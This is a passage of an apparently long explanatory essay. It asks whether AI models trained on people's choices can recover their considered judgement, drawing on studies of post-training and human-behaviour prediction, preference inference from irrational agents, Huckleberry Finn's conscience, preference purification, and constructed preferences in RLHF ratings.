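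Pain is an outcome, but an imperfect measure of damage, because people with similar knees can feel different amounts of pain. Still, if an algorithm that sees only the X-ray can predict pain that the clinicians' grades don't account for, the image must contain something relevant that the grades leave out. That is probably physical damage, although the algorithm might also detect signs of which group a patient belongs to.

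Kleinberg et al. attribute the clinicians' errors to implicit bias, prejudice that people aren't aware of. If they are right, many of the errors are lapses, since most clinicians would on reflection want to grade every knee by the same standard. Or the grading rules may leave out some kinds of damage. A clinician who followed such rules carefully would give the same grade after an hour's thought, and a model that predicted that grade would match the clinician's considered judgement, but the patient would be no better off.

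Kleinberg et al. also describe a 2013 experiment in which researchers asked radiologists to review a series of medical images and added a picture of a gorilla to the last one. A large share of the radiologists didn't notice it. Presumably they would all have agreed that it was there if someone had pointed it out, so these were mistakes by their own standards. We can't tell from the knee study which of the clinicians' mistakes were of this kind.

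Whose judgement counts also depends on what the algorithm is for. An assistant that stands in for a clinician should arguably copy that clinician's considered judgement. But a patient deciding whether to have knee surgery wants to know what is wrong with the knee, and has little reason to prefer a faithful copy of someone's opinion.

### Language models trained to be helpful

Most digital twins run on language models trained in two stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason step by step and give answers that people approve of. This second stage, called post-training, produces the assistants that most people use.

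Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how each stage of training affects a model's predictions of human behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads the transcript of one person's session and predicts each response. They scored the predictions with log loss.

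Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, across three families of models. The differences were small. Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. By convention, a value of 0.2 is considered small. But the gap grew over successive generations of the Qwen models, from 0.02 to 0.04, then 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

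In the experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered the share of responses that models predicted correctly. Post-training may make models overconfident, which log loss penalises even when a model's best guess is right, but overconfidence alone would not lower the share of correct predictions.

Binz and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb and have biases, that base models learn these from human writing, and that post-training replaces them with correct answers. This fits the digital twins that refused the vaccine far less often than the people they represented, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, The Decoder's news report on the study, gives an average gap of 0.12 for reasoning tasks and 0.06 for economic games, but the largest gap, 0.18,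 was for experiments about language. Some of those experiments ask people which words come to mind or how similar two words are, and it makes little sense to call an ordinary answer a mistake. For these tasks, Binz and colleagues give the simpler explanation that post-training moves a model away from its original job of predicting human language.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that post-training sometimes improved models' predictions of people's decisions but more often worsened them. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people made while bargaining, negotiating and playing other games over several rounds. The base model's predictions correlated more strongly with people's decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's did in 22. Telling the models to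 predict what a human would do barely changed this pattern.

In games with only one round, the result was the opposite. Post-trained models won about four comparisons for each one they lost. On choices between lotteries, they won about two for each loss. Their predictions for the one-round games were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a standard solution in game theory in which no player can do better by changing only their own move. People's choices in these games were also fairly close to it, so predictions near the equilibrium were accurate. Over several rounds, people start to reward or punish what the other player did earlier, and the standard solution predicts their choices less well.

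The two studies seem to disagree about lotteries, since Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every kind of experiment, including risky choices. The difference may come from what the models were shown and how they were scored. Shapira and colleagues showed a model one lottery problem at a time and compared its prediction with the share of about 30 people who chose each option. In the Psych-201 test, models were given a person's earlier responses from the same session and predicted the next one. Base models may be better at using this history, as they were in the games with several rounds.

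The base models' advantage seems to come mostly from predicting how people in general respond. When Binz and colleagues added facts about each participant to the transcripts, such as age, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, the predictions barely changed. Perhaps the participant's earlier responses already contained most of the useful information in those facts. Either way, the study is not evidence that base models learn a particular individual's mistakes.

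Post-training does not always make a model worse at predicting behaviour; the effect depends on what the training rewards. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model further trained on human responses from some of the same experiments. It was better at predicting behaviour in new tasks too, with an average improvement of 0.28.

A developer who chose a model for a digital twin by how accurately it predicted people's choices would therefore often pick a base model or something like Centaur. Neither study supports the conclusion that the ordinary assistant, which makes fewer human mistakes, is closer to what people would decide on reflection. Psych-201 contains people's responses but not what they thought of them later, and Binz and colleagues did not check whether the post-trained models' wrong predictions were better choices. People can also reasonably reject the Nash equilibrium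 as a standard of correctness. Someone who loses money by turning down an insulting offer may still think a week later that they were right to refuse.

A language model can also give different answers about what people would do and what they should do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models both questions about situations such as whether to report someone, where loyalty can be a reason not to. The answers diverged, and the size of the gap depended on the model's size and post-training. Asking a digital twin what someone should do may therefore not reveal the considered judgement of the person it represents. The model could answer from its own idea of what is right, or from what its trainers approved of, and the person may not share either.

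## Whether choices alone can show which of them were mistakes

The comparisons in chess, medicine and social media all needed information besides the choices themselves, such as an engine's move or a patient's pain. Most people's records lack such information, but a tester might still hope to find the mistakes by looking for the right patterns in enough choices.

### Two explanations of the same snack orders

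Suppose a man orders snacks through a delivery app. He picks fruit 94% of the time during the day, but after 10 p.m. he picks crisps 80% of the time. His tastes may change, so that he enjoys crisps more late at night and chooses well at all hours. Or he may be biased, caring about his health as much at midnight as at noon but giving too little weight to anything that isn't immediate when he is tired.

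We can make both explanations precise by giving each snack points for how much he enjoys it now and for how he will feel the next day. The table shows the sum of the two. On the taste explanation, crisps are worth 30 more points of enjoyment at night. On the bias explanation, at night he counts the next day's points at half their value.

| | Fruit | Crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, on either explanation | 20 + 80 = 100 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
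| Night, if his taste changes | 20 + 80 = 100 | 90 + 20 = 110 |
| Night, if he is biased | 20 + 40 = 60 | 60 + 10 = 70 |

Under either explanation, fruit leads by 20 points during the day and crisps lead by 10 at night. Suppose also that he sometimes picks the snack with fewer points, and that every ten points of lead multiply the odds in the leading snack's favour by four. The odds are then 16 to 1 for fruit during the day, which is 94%, and 4 to 1 for crisps at night, which is 80%. Each order in the record, including the held-out ones, therefore has the same probability under both explanations, so their choice accuracy and log loss will be identical even if the tester has ten years of orders.

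The man's late-night crisps orders could reflect a change in taste or a bias, and these explanations have opposite implications for which orders were mistakes. Suppose that 100 held-out late-night orders include 80 for crisps and 20 for fruit, and that a model predicts crisps every time. Its choice accuracy is 80%. If the man's taste changes at night, he would order crisps every time on reflection, so the 20 fruit orders were random errors and the model's judgement accuracy is 100%. If he is biased, he would order fruit every time on reflection, so the 80 crisps orders were mistakes and the model's judgement accuracy is zero. The limits on judgement accuracy calculated for the woman and her television series depended on knowing the lapse rate. Here that rate is either 20% or 80%, and we can't tell which from the orders alone.

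A tester could look for a new kind of order that separates the two explanations. If the man orders in the afternoon for delivery at half past ten that night, the taste explanation predicts crisps and the bias explanation predicts fruit. If he orders fruit, the taste explanation is wrong as it stands, but someone could repair it by saying that he enjoys crisps more at night only when he buys them on impulse. The revised explanation sounds contrived, but it fits every order so far and still implies that his late-night crisps were good choices.

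### Any behaviour fits any set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a repair like this is always available. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions and has to infer both parts from them.

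Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data could not help. Even then, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. One could claim that the man most wants to eat gravel, and that his planner turns this wish into orders for fruit and crisps.

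The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. They argue that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit. Suppose, to keep things short, that the man always orders fruit during the day and crisps at night. The three pairs would then be:

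| What he values | How he decides | Which orders were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He follows a fixed rule: fruit by day, crisps by night | None |
| Whatever he in fact orders | He picks what he values most | None |
| Anything except what he in fact orders | He picks what he values least | All of them |

The argument that these beat the explanation we would want has three steps:

1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward function can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
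2. Each pair in the table consists of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, such as "give 1 to the snack he orders and 0 to every other". All three are therefore close to the minimum.
3. A sensible account of the person needs much more information, because it has to include the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to specify why this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

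The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but don't prove. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is very short.

Another of their results doesn't need the third step. For any pair of values and planner that fits the behaviour, there is another with all the values reversed and a planner that aims for the opposite of whatever it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a man who wants to be healthy and sometimes fails from a man who wants to be ill and usually fails.

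Nobody would believe the second description, but rejecting it requires an assumption about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's wants and failings all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A tester can safely rely on such an assumption to dismiss the man who wants to be ill. Dismissing either the taste explanation or the bias explanation is much less safe, because plenty of real people fit each of them.

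People also don't share assumptions about what counts as a mistake in some of the cases a tester would care about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery problems much like the one in which many people switch their choice when both chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original values. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

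Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he thinks it is still far from solved.

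Christiano explains that accuracy stops being a guide, because a perfectly accurate model of a person would only imitate them. Doing better than the person requires a model of their mistakes, to identify which parts of their behaviour to throw out. He writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Finding out what the brain is built to achieve wouldn't be enough either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean when they talk about what they want.

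Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple account of their errors is about right. His example is driving from one place to another, as opposed to designing a city or running a company. Reordering groceries is probably narrow enough too, but deciding to leave a job or a marriage probably isn't, because people disagree about what would count as a mistake.

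### Working out a bias from a route

These results apply when any planner is possible. A researcher who allows only a few kinds of bias can learn a good deal from choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* allows for random error, false beliefs and one form of impatience, and estimates these together with the person's preferences.

Hyperbolic discounting is a form of impatience in which the value someone places on a thing falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. It can produce the kind of reversal seen in the Amsterdam snack experiment, where many people chose a healthy snack in advance and an unhealthy one on the day.

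The researchers illustrate this with a simulated person, Alice, who is walking to lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a doughnut shop. One branch is a little closer to where she starts, and the other is beside the shortest path to the café. Alice walks towards the café but turns off when she is almost there and eats at the doughnut branch beside the path.

A steady preference doesn't explain this route well. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if she had wanted the café all along, she would have kept walking. Hyperbolic discounting does explain it. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 to her and the café 18, and that she divides each value by one plus the number of steps to get there. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

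| | Closer doughnut branch | Doughnut branch on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 steps: 10/5 = 2.00 | 5 steps: 10/6 = 1.67 | 7 steps: 18/8 = 2.25 |
| Four steps later | Behind her | 1 step: 10/2 = 5.00 | 3 steps: 18/4 = 4.50 |

At the start the café is the most attractive option, so she sets off for it. Once she is a step away from a doughnut, the doughnut becomes more attractive. Given her route and these distances, the café must be worth more than 16, or she would have gone to the closer doughnut branch, and less than 20, or she would have walked past the other one. So an observer who sees her eat a doughnut can infer that she values the café more than the doughnut.

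Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. A second simulated person, Beth, has similar preferences but does foresee it, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts. Her detour would make little sense for someone who was never tempted.

Both routes have other explanations. Alice may not have known that the closer branch was open, or may prefer the doughnuts at the other one. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, she may have been heading there and settled for the café. People asked to explain the routes without any background favoured explanations like these over temptation, and the researchers' model also ranked them higher. But another group, who knew that Alice and Beth had accurate information and had gone to the café before, rated temptation highest. The ratings changed because this group knew more about Alice's and Beth's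 beliefs, which they hadn't learned from the routes.

The researchers also tried a case in which someone eats doughnuts on two days out of three. A model that allows only for random error implies that the person prefers doughnuts. The model with hyperbolic discounting gave a probability of 59% that they prefer the café, and 54% of 50 human judges thought so too. This illustrates that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but both figures are close to 50%. The match with the judges is also weak evidence that the model is right, because the judges may share its assumption that people give in to doughnuts but not to vegetables.

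### What mistakes can reveal when their form is known

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's if the observer knows about the bias. They simulated people with known preferences and biases, then measured how much an observer could learn about the preferences from the behaviour. They used simulations because they would have had no way to check the answer with real people.

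In one simulation, a driver merges into traffic and an observer tries to infer which of four sets of priorities the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the priorities, so the observer learns almost nothing: its log loss is 1.383, compared with 1.386 for treating all four sets as equally likely. A driver who plans only three steps ahead behaves differently if speed matters a lot, and goes off the road to overtake. The observer's log loss then falls to 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four sets down to two equally likely ones.

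Random error can be informative for a similar reason. If the man with the delivery app always chose the snack with more points, his orders would show only which snack was ahead. Because he sometimes chooses the other one, an observer who knows how a lead affects the odds can also compare the sizes of the leads. Odds of 16 to 1 for fruit by day and 4 to 1 for crisps at night mean that fruit's lead by day is twice as large as crisps' lead at night.

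An observer's conclusions about a person's preferences depend heavily on what the observer assumes about the person's bias. Chan and colleagues compared an observer who knew the bias with one who made the usual assumption that every departure from rationality is random error. The second observer could end up with worse beliefs about the person's preferences than if they had ignored the behaviour. For example, a person in a simulated maze walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. An observer who assumes random error concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

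The observer often needed to know only the type of bias, not its strength. Treating a person who plans only a few steps ahead as someone who discounts the future too steeply also gave much better results than assuming random error. This is encouraging for a tester who knows that someone is impulsive but can't say how impulsive. But Chan and colleagues chose the biases in their simulations themselves, so the results show how useful it is to know the type of bias, but they don't show how to discover it from a real person's choices.

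### Fitting preferences and flaws together

A researcher can test a joint account of preferences and flaws on held-out choices. Abels and colleagues did this in October 2026 with the three language models that played economic games after being told what to value. Their account gives each player a set of priorities and five possible flaws. A player may discount later rounds, plan only one round ahead, choose imprecisely when options are close, tend to repeat or avoid the last move, or sometimes pick at random.

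They estimated all of this from three quarters of the game scenarios and predicted the choices in the rest. They kept every repetition of a scenario on the same side of the split, so the predictions couldn't benefit from near-duplicates. The fitted priorities and flaws predicted choices in new scenarios of the same game better than an account without flaws did. In most comparisons, they also predicted choices in a different game at least as accurately as assuming that the player followed that game's instructions perfectly.

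This is good evidence that flaws help to explain the choices, but much weaker evidence that Abels and colleagues separated priorities from flaws correctly. They write that estimating both together "does not establish a unique separation" between the two. A player that gives little to a shared fund may care little about the other player, fail to think about later rounds, or discount what happens in them. An account that attributes the choices less to one of these causes and more to another may predict them just as well.

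Some of the separation comes from decisions the researchers made before they saw any data. If a player cares twice as much about everything but is half as sensitive to differences in value, its choices stay the same. Abels and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by making the sizes of the main priorities add up to one. They also told each player the rule its partner would follow, so they didn't have to guess what the player believed about its partner. And they set up the estimation to favour accounts that attribute fewer flaws to the player when the choices don't decide between them. A tester who did the same with the snack orders would favour the taste explanation because it needs no bias, even though the orders don't support it any more strongly.

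Tests of the same models also showed that the answer can depend on which choices one collects. The researchers gave the models a separate set of one-off choices, based on standard tests of people's preferences. Without instructions about what to value, the models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in these tests, but almost none in the games. Poor planning doesn't fully explain this gap, because the gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The two sets of choices don't settle whether the generous answers reflect the models' real values and the games were a lapse, or whether the games show what the models really value.

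### What has to be added to the choices

A tester therefore needs either an assumption about the form mistakes take or evidence other than the choices to find mistakes in a record. That assumption may also have to cover which side to take when a person's own preferences conflict.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives an example in which a dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. An impulsive system in the dieter's mind values the doughnut at 1 and the kale at 0. A deliberate system values the kale at 1 and the doughnut at −1. The deliberate system makes the choice, but it takes effort to override the impulse. Suppose this effort costs three times what the impulsive system would lose:

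doughnut now: −1

kale now: 1 − 3 × 1 = −2

The dieter eats the doughnut. Now suppose the choice is about tomorrow's snack, and that the deliberate system counts tomorrow at 0.9 of its value and the impulsive system at only 0.5:

doughnut tomorrow: 0.9 × −1 = −0.9

kale tomorrow: 0.9 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.6

The dieter commits to the kale. Peysakhovich can call today's doughnut a mistake because he assumes, as he acknowledges, that the deliberate system's values are the person's true ones. Someone who assumed this of the impulsive system's values would call the kale the mistake and predict the same choices. So even a researcher who had measured every number in this model correctly would still have to decide which system's values are the person's own.

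Other evidence can come from how a person reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand against an opponent, Bob, who is behaving as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This is harder with a person, because nobody has labelled the parts of their brain. One could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but this helps only if one assumes that she wants the same thing on both occasions.

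New conditions are another source of evidence, and they are also where a wrong explanation does harm. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that recommends one of two treatments. They ask what it would recommend to patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. They construct two sets of beliefs that the system might have about the disease, both consistent with everything observed so far. Under the first set, the new patients do well 20% of the time with treatment A and 80% with treatment B, while under the second the figures are 80% and 40%. The system's past behaviour therefore doesn't show which treatment it would recommend, although in other cases Bellot and colleagues can at least rule out some decisions.

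The snack orders are similar. An assistant that only has to predict what the man will order tonight can use either explanation. But if it can place the order for him in the afternoon, which snack it should order depends on which explanation is right. To choose between them, a tester could check whether he has ever blocked the app after 10 p.m., or ask him the next morning what he thinks of the order. Either kind of evidence supports the bias explanation only if he is a better judge of what he wants when he blocks the app, or the next morning, than when he orders crisps.

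## Whether considered judgement is always the better guide

When someone chooses a snack, their calmer judgement often deserves more trust than the choice they make. But a lapse is defined only as a choice that differs from considered judgement, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. If careful thought would lead someone to a worse decision, a model with perfect judgement accuracy will make that worse decision for them.

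### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Philosophers usually discuss this possibility through Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a boy of 13 or 14 from the slave state of Missouri, is rafting down the Mississippi with Jim, who is running away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty because, by the only morality he knows, he is helping to rob a woman who never did him any harm. He resolves to turn Jim in, feels better at once, and sets off in a canoe to do it. But when two men hunting runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says "white", and afterwards thinks he has been weak and wicked.

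Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Bennett points out that Huck can argue for turning Jim in, because of what he owes Miss Watson and because Jim plans to steal his own children from their owner, but has no argument for protecting him. Huck just loses his resolve when Jim calls him his only friend, and feels sick when Jim praises him for keeping his promise.

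Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their sympathies, since a mother may be wrong to keep a frightened, sick child away from the doctor. But he compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who told his generals that mass murder was hard for men who kept their human feelings, and praised them for carrying on. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to this inner conflict. If Himmler had given in to his feelings and spared people, he would have acted against principles he had held for years, and a test that treats every departure from considered judgement as an error would have counted his mercy as one.

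Bennett holds that Huck does the right thing through weakness of will. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply, takes this to mean that irrationality has triumphed over reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly disagrees that Huck is simply being irrational. According to *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke, 2020), she thinks Huck's time with Jim has given him constant evidence that Jim is a person like himself. Huck has come to see Jim that way without putting it into words, and this is largely why he can't hand Jim over. In her view, Huck therefore acts for a good reason and deserves credit for it, although he couldn't say what the reason was.

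Arpaly made the general case in "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000). Her example is Emily, who has long believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she grows restless and sad. The research doesn't use her talents, and the people who thrive there are unlike her. She notices all this but ignores it whenever she deliberates, because she finds it hard to give up a long-held belief. One day she quits on impulse, calls herself lazy, and feels relieved.

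Arpaly argues that a person's best judgement is just one of their beliefs and can leave out reasons they have noticed. They can still act on those reasons. If Emily's reasons for leaving were strong enough, quitting was more rational than staying would have been, given everything she knew and wanted. The argument is a way to assess what Emily did, not advice to ignore one's judgement.

A student who quits out of laziness might feel and say exactly the same things as Emily. The two cases differ in whether the feelings respond to a real reason to quit. If Emily is miserable in the laboratory but works happily for long hours on other things, Arpaly's explanation seems more plausible than laziness. A record of what she did over several years could therefore contain evidence about her reasons that she would leave out of any account of what she ought to do.

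### Would more reflection have changed Huck's mind?

One can reply that Huck made his judgement in a hurry, as a frightened boy who had grown up among slave owners, so it was never a considered one. With enough careful thought, he would have seen that slavery was wrong, and protecting Jim would then have matched his considered judgement.

The novel gives this reply little support. The more Huck thinks about what he is doing, the guiltier he feels, and he blames the situation on his earlier "not thinking". Later, when he has time to consider the matter again, he writes a note telling Miss Watson where Jim is, then tears it up, still believing he may go to hell for doing so.

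The best support for the reply is Clarke's argument that Huck could have reasoned his way out of believing he should turn Jim in. Huck already disapproved of sales that split up slave families, and he lived across the river from Illinois, a free state, so he could have considered that slavery might be wrong. Clarke also describes what happens after Huck fails to turn Jim in, gives up on moral deliberation and decides always to do whatever is easiest at the time. Near the end of the book, relatives of Huck's friend Tom Sawyer are holding Jim in a cabin on their plantation. Huck and Tom could free him easily, but they spend three weeks acting out a prison escape like the ones in Tom's favourite novels. They fill the cabin with rats and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food. It damages his teeth, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked.

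This is a serious problem for both Bennett and Arpaly. Whether sympathy or a half-conscious recognition of Jim as a person stopped Huck in the canoe, it did not stop him here. It had also failed earlier, when he felt sorry for the man who owned Jim's children and not for the children.

Whether reflection would have changed Huck's mind depends on what reflection includes. Thinking longer about the beliefs he already had would probably not have been enough. A long talk with an abolitionist might have changed his mind, but a talk with a persuasive slave owner could have had the opposite effect. If a tester keeps adding arguments until Huck reaches the answer the tester approves of, the result is the tester's judgement, not Huck's. The test's definition allows only the information available at the time, and by that definition Huck's considered judgement was quite possibly to turn Jim in. Even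 if a model predicted that judgement correctly, the judgement would still be a terrible guide to what to do.

### The inner rational agent

Huck at least has a clear view of what he should do. In many ordinary decisions, people may have no such view to model.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise many behavioural economists for treating a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that it treats people as if each had a perfectly rational agent inside, trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. No psychological theory explains how such an agent would think, and economists assume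 that it would have consistent preferences.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, typically valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for a person's valuation to depend so much on whether they already own the mug, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

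Infante and colleagues imagine a man called Joe, who picks whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that these facts determine one correct choice. If they don't, SuperReasoner will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and choosing it would not be a reasoning error. His choices could then depend on the display as much as Joe's do, and removing Joe's mistakes would not reveal a fixed preference.

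The objection doesn't apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. The gym members who overpaid for their visits are similar, at least if they weren't using the contract to push themselves to go.

Hausman replied that one can identify someone's real preference without assuming an inner agent. He argued that if Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is good evidence he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regret depends on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which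 situation brings out his true self doesn't help, since his answer could also depend on where he is when we ask.

This answer works because Joe is an invented person whose views change with his surroundings. How many real people are like him is an empirical question. In Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, the people who kept their phone limits for weeks seem to have had steadier views than Joe.

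*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, defining purified preferences as those a person would have if their attitudes were made consistent with as few changes as possible. This definition needs only a standard of consistency, so it doesn't assume a hidden reasoner inside the person. Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, knows that the choice is hers, and intends to have the cake. Replacing the last of these attitudes with an intention to have the fruit would make them consistent.

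But the article acknowledges that several repairs can be equally small. The woman could also become consistent by caring a little less about her health. Huck could have become consistent by giving up either his loyalty to Jim or his belief that one person can own another, and consistency alone doesn't favour giving up the belief.

A tester can allow for people like Joe by asking for their judgement in more than one setting. Suppose someone reconsiders 100 yes-or-no decisions, once in a setting like the cafeteria and once in one like the mirror, and gives the same answer both times for 80 of them. A model matches 72 of those 80, or 90%. If it matches the mirror answer on all of the other 20, it scores 92% against the mirror answers and 72% against the cafeteria answers. Neither is the true score, because the person has no settled judgement on those 20 decisions.

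Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could keep much of their method if they claimed less for it. They compare it to modelling where unemployed people live. The modeller has to assign someone with two homes to one of them, but nobody thinks this shows which home is the real one. A tester could likewise count the mirror answer, as long as they report this as a convention.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

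A stronger version of this worry is that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a language model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get higher ratings. This assumes that the ratings express preferences.

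Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish a genuine preference, which stays much the same over time and across different wordings, from a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They also describe non-attitudes, where the person has no view but answers anyway. A rating can also be wrong because the rater misreads the task.

Researchers searched a dataset called PRISM for people who had rated identical exchanges more than once, and found 44 cases in which the person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes,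 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in the rating process, and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 70.8% of 281 comparisons the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

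These results show that a person can give a precise answer with little basis for it, but they don't show that most preferences are constructed. The 44 cases included only those where the scores had already disagreed, and the researchers decided which category each belonged in. The rewordings came from only three pairs of requests. Rating a chatbot's greeting also matters much less to people than spending their own money.

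If a preference is constructed, a high score on held-out choices could mean that the model has learned how the person constructs it. A model that is told whether a student is selling a mug or choosing one could correctly predict about $7 in the first case and $3 in the second. It would have learned how the student responds to each question, which helps predict sales but doesn't show what the mug is worth to the student.

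Test-retest consistency doesn't solve this if the wording stays the same, because the student may construct the same answer each time. Changing the wording is a better check. If someone picks one option in 75% of a wide range of settings, we can reasonably say they have a weak preference for it. But if their choices change with the wording, the model may have learned mainly about the wording. And if they have no real attitude on the question, a considered judgement has nothing to correct.

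### When thinking makes a choice worse

If people construct some of their preferences when asked, careful thought may produce a different preference rather than a more accurate one. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, published in 1993 as "Introspecting about Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction". Students chose a poster to take home from a set that included reproductions of famous paintings and humorous posters. Those who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely to choose a humorous one. A few weeks later, they were less happy with their posters than the students who had not analysed their reasons.

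Wilson and colleagues attribute this to some reasons being easier to put into words than others. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than what one likes about a painting, so people who have to give reasons for their choice of poster persuade themselves that they prefer the funny one. Their initial feeling returns later, after they have hung the poster.

The poster experiment had a small sample and concerned a choice that depends almost entirely on taste. Some psychologists in the same area of research went further and argued that people make better complex choices, such as which car or flat to pick, if a puzzle distracts them than if they think about the options. In 2015, Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no such advantage in a large replication, and their review of earlier studies suggested that the positive results came mostly from small samples. These findings are a reason not to rely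 heavily on the poster experiment, though they don't refute it, since it tested something different.

Even so, the experiment suggests a risk in measuring considered judgement by asking for written reasons. Choosing a pension requires working through the figures, and the main considerations are easy to state. But someone choosing a picture, a flat or a partner may know things about their own reactions that they can't put into words, as Emily did about her doctorate.

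What people say on reflection can also be a way of presenting themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research on survey respondents who answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. People also give answers that sound more respectable. Researchers who check surveys against official turnout records find that some people who say they voted did not. Someone who says they would ideally read more serious novels may mean it, or may like to see themselves as a person with that ideal.

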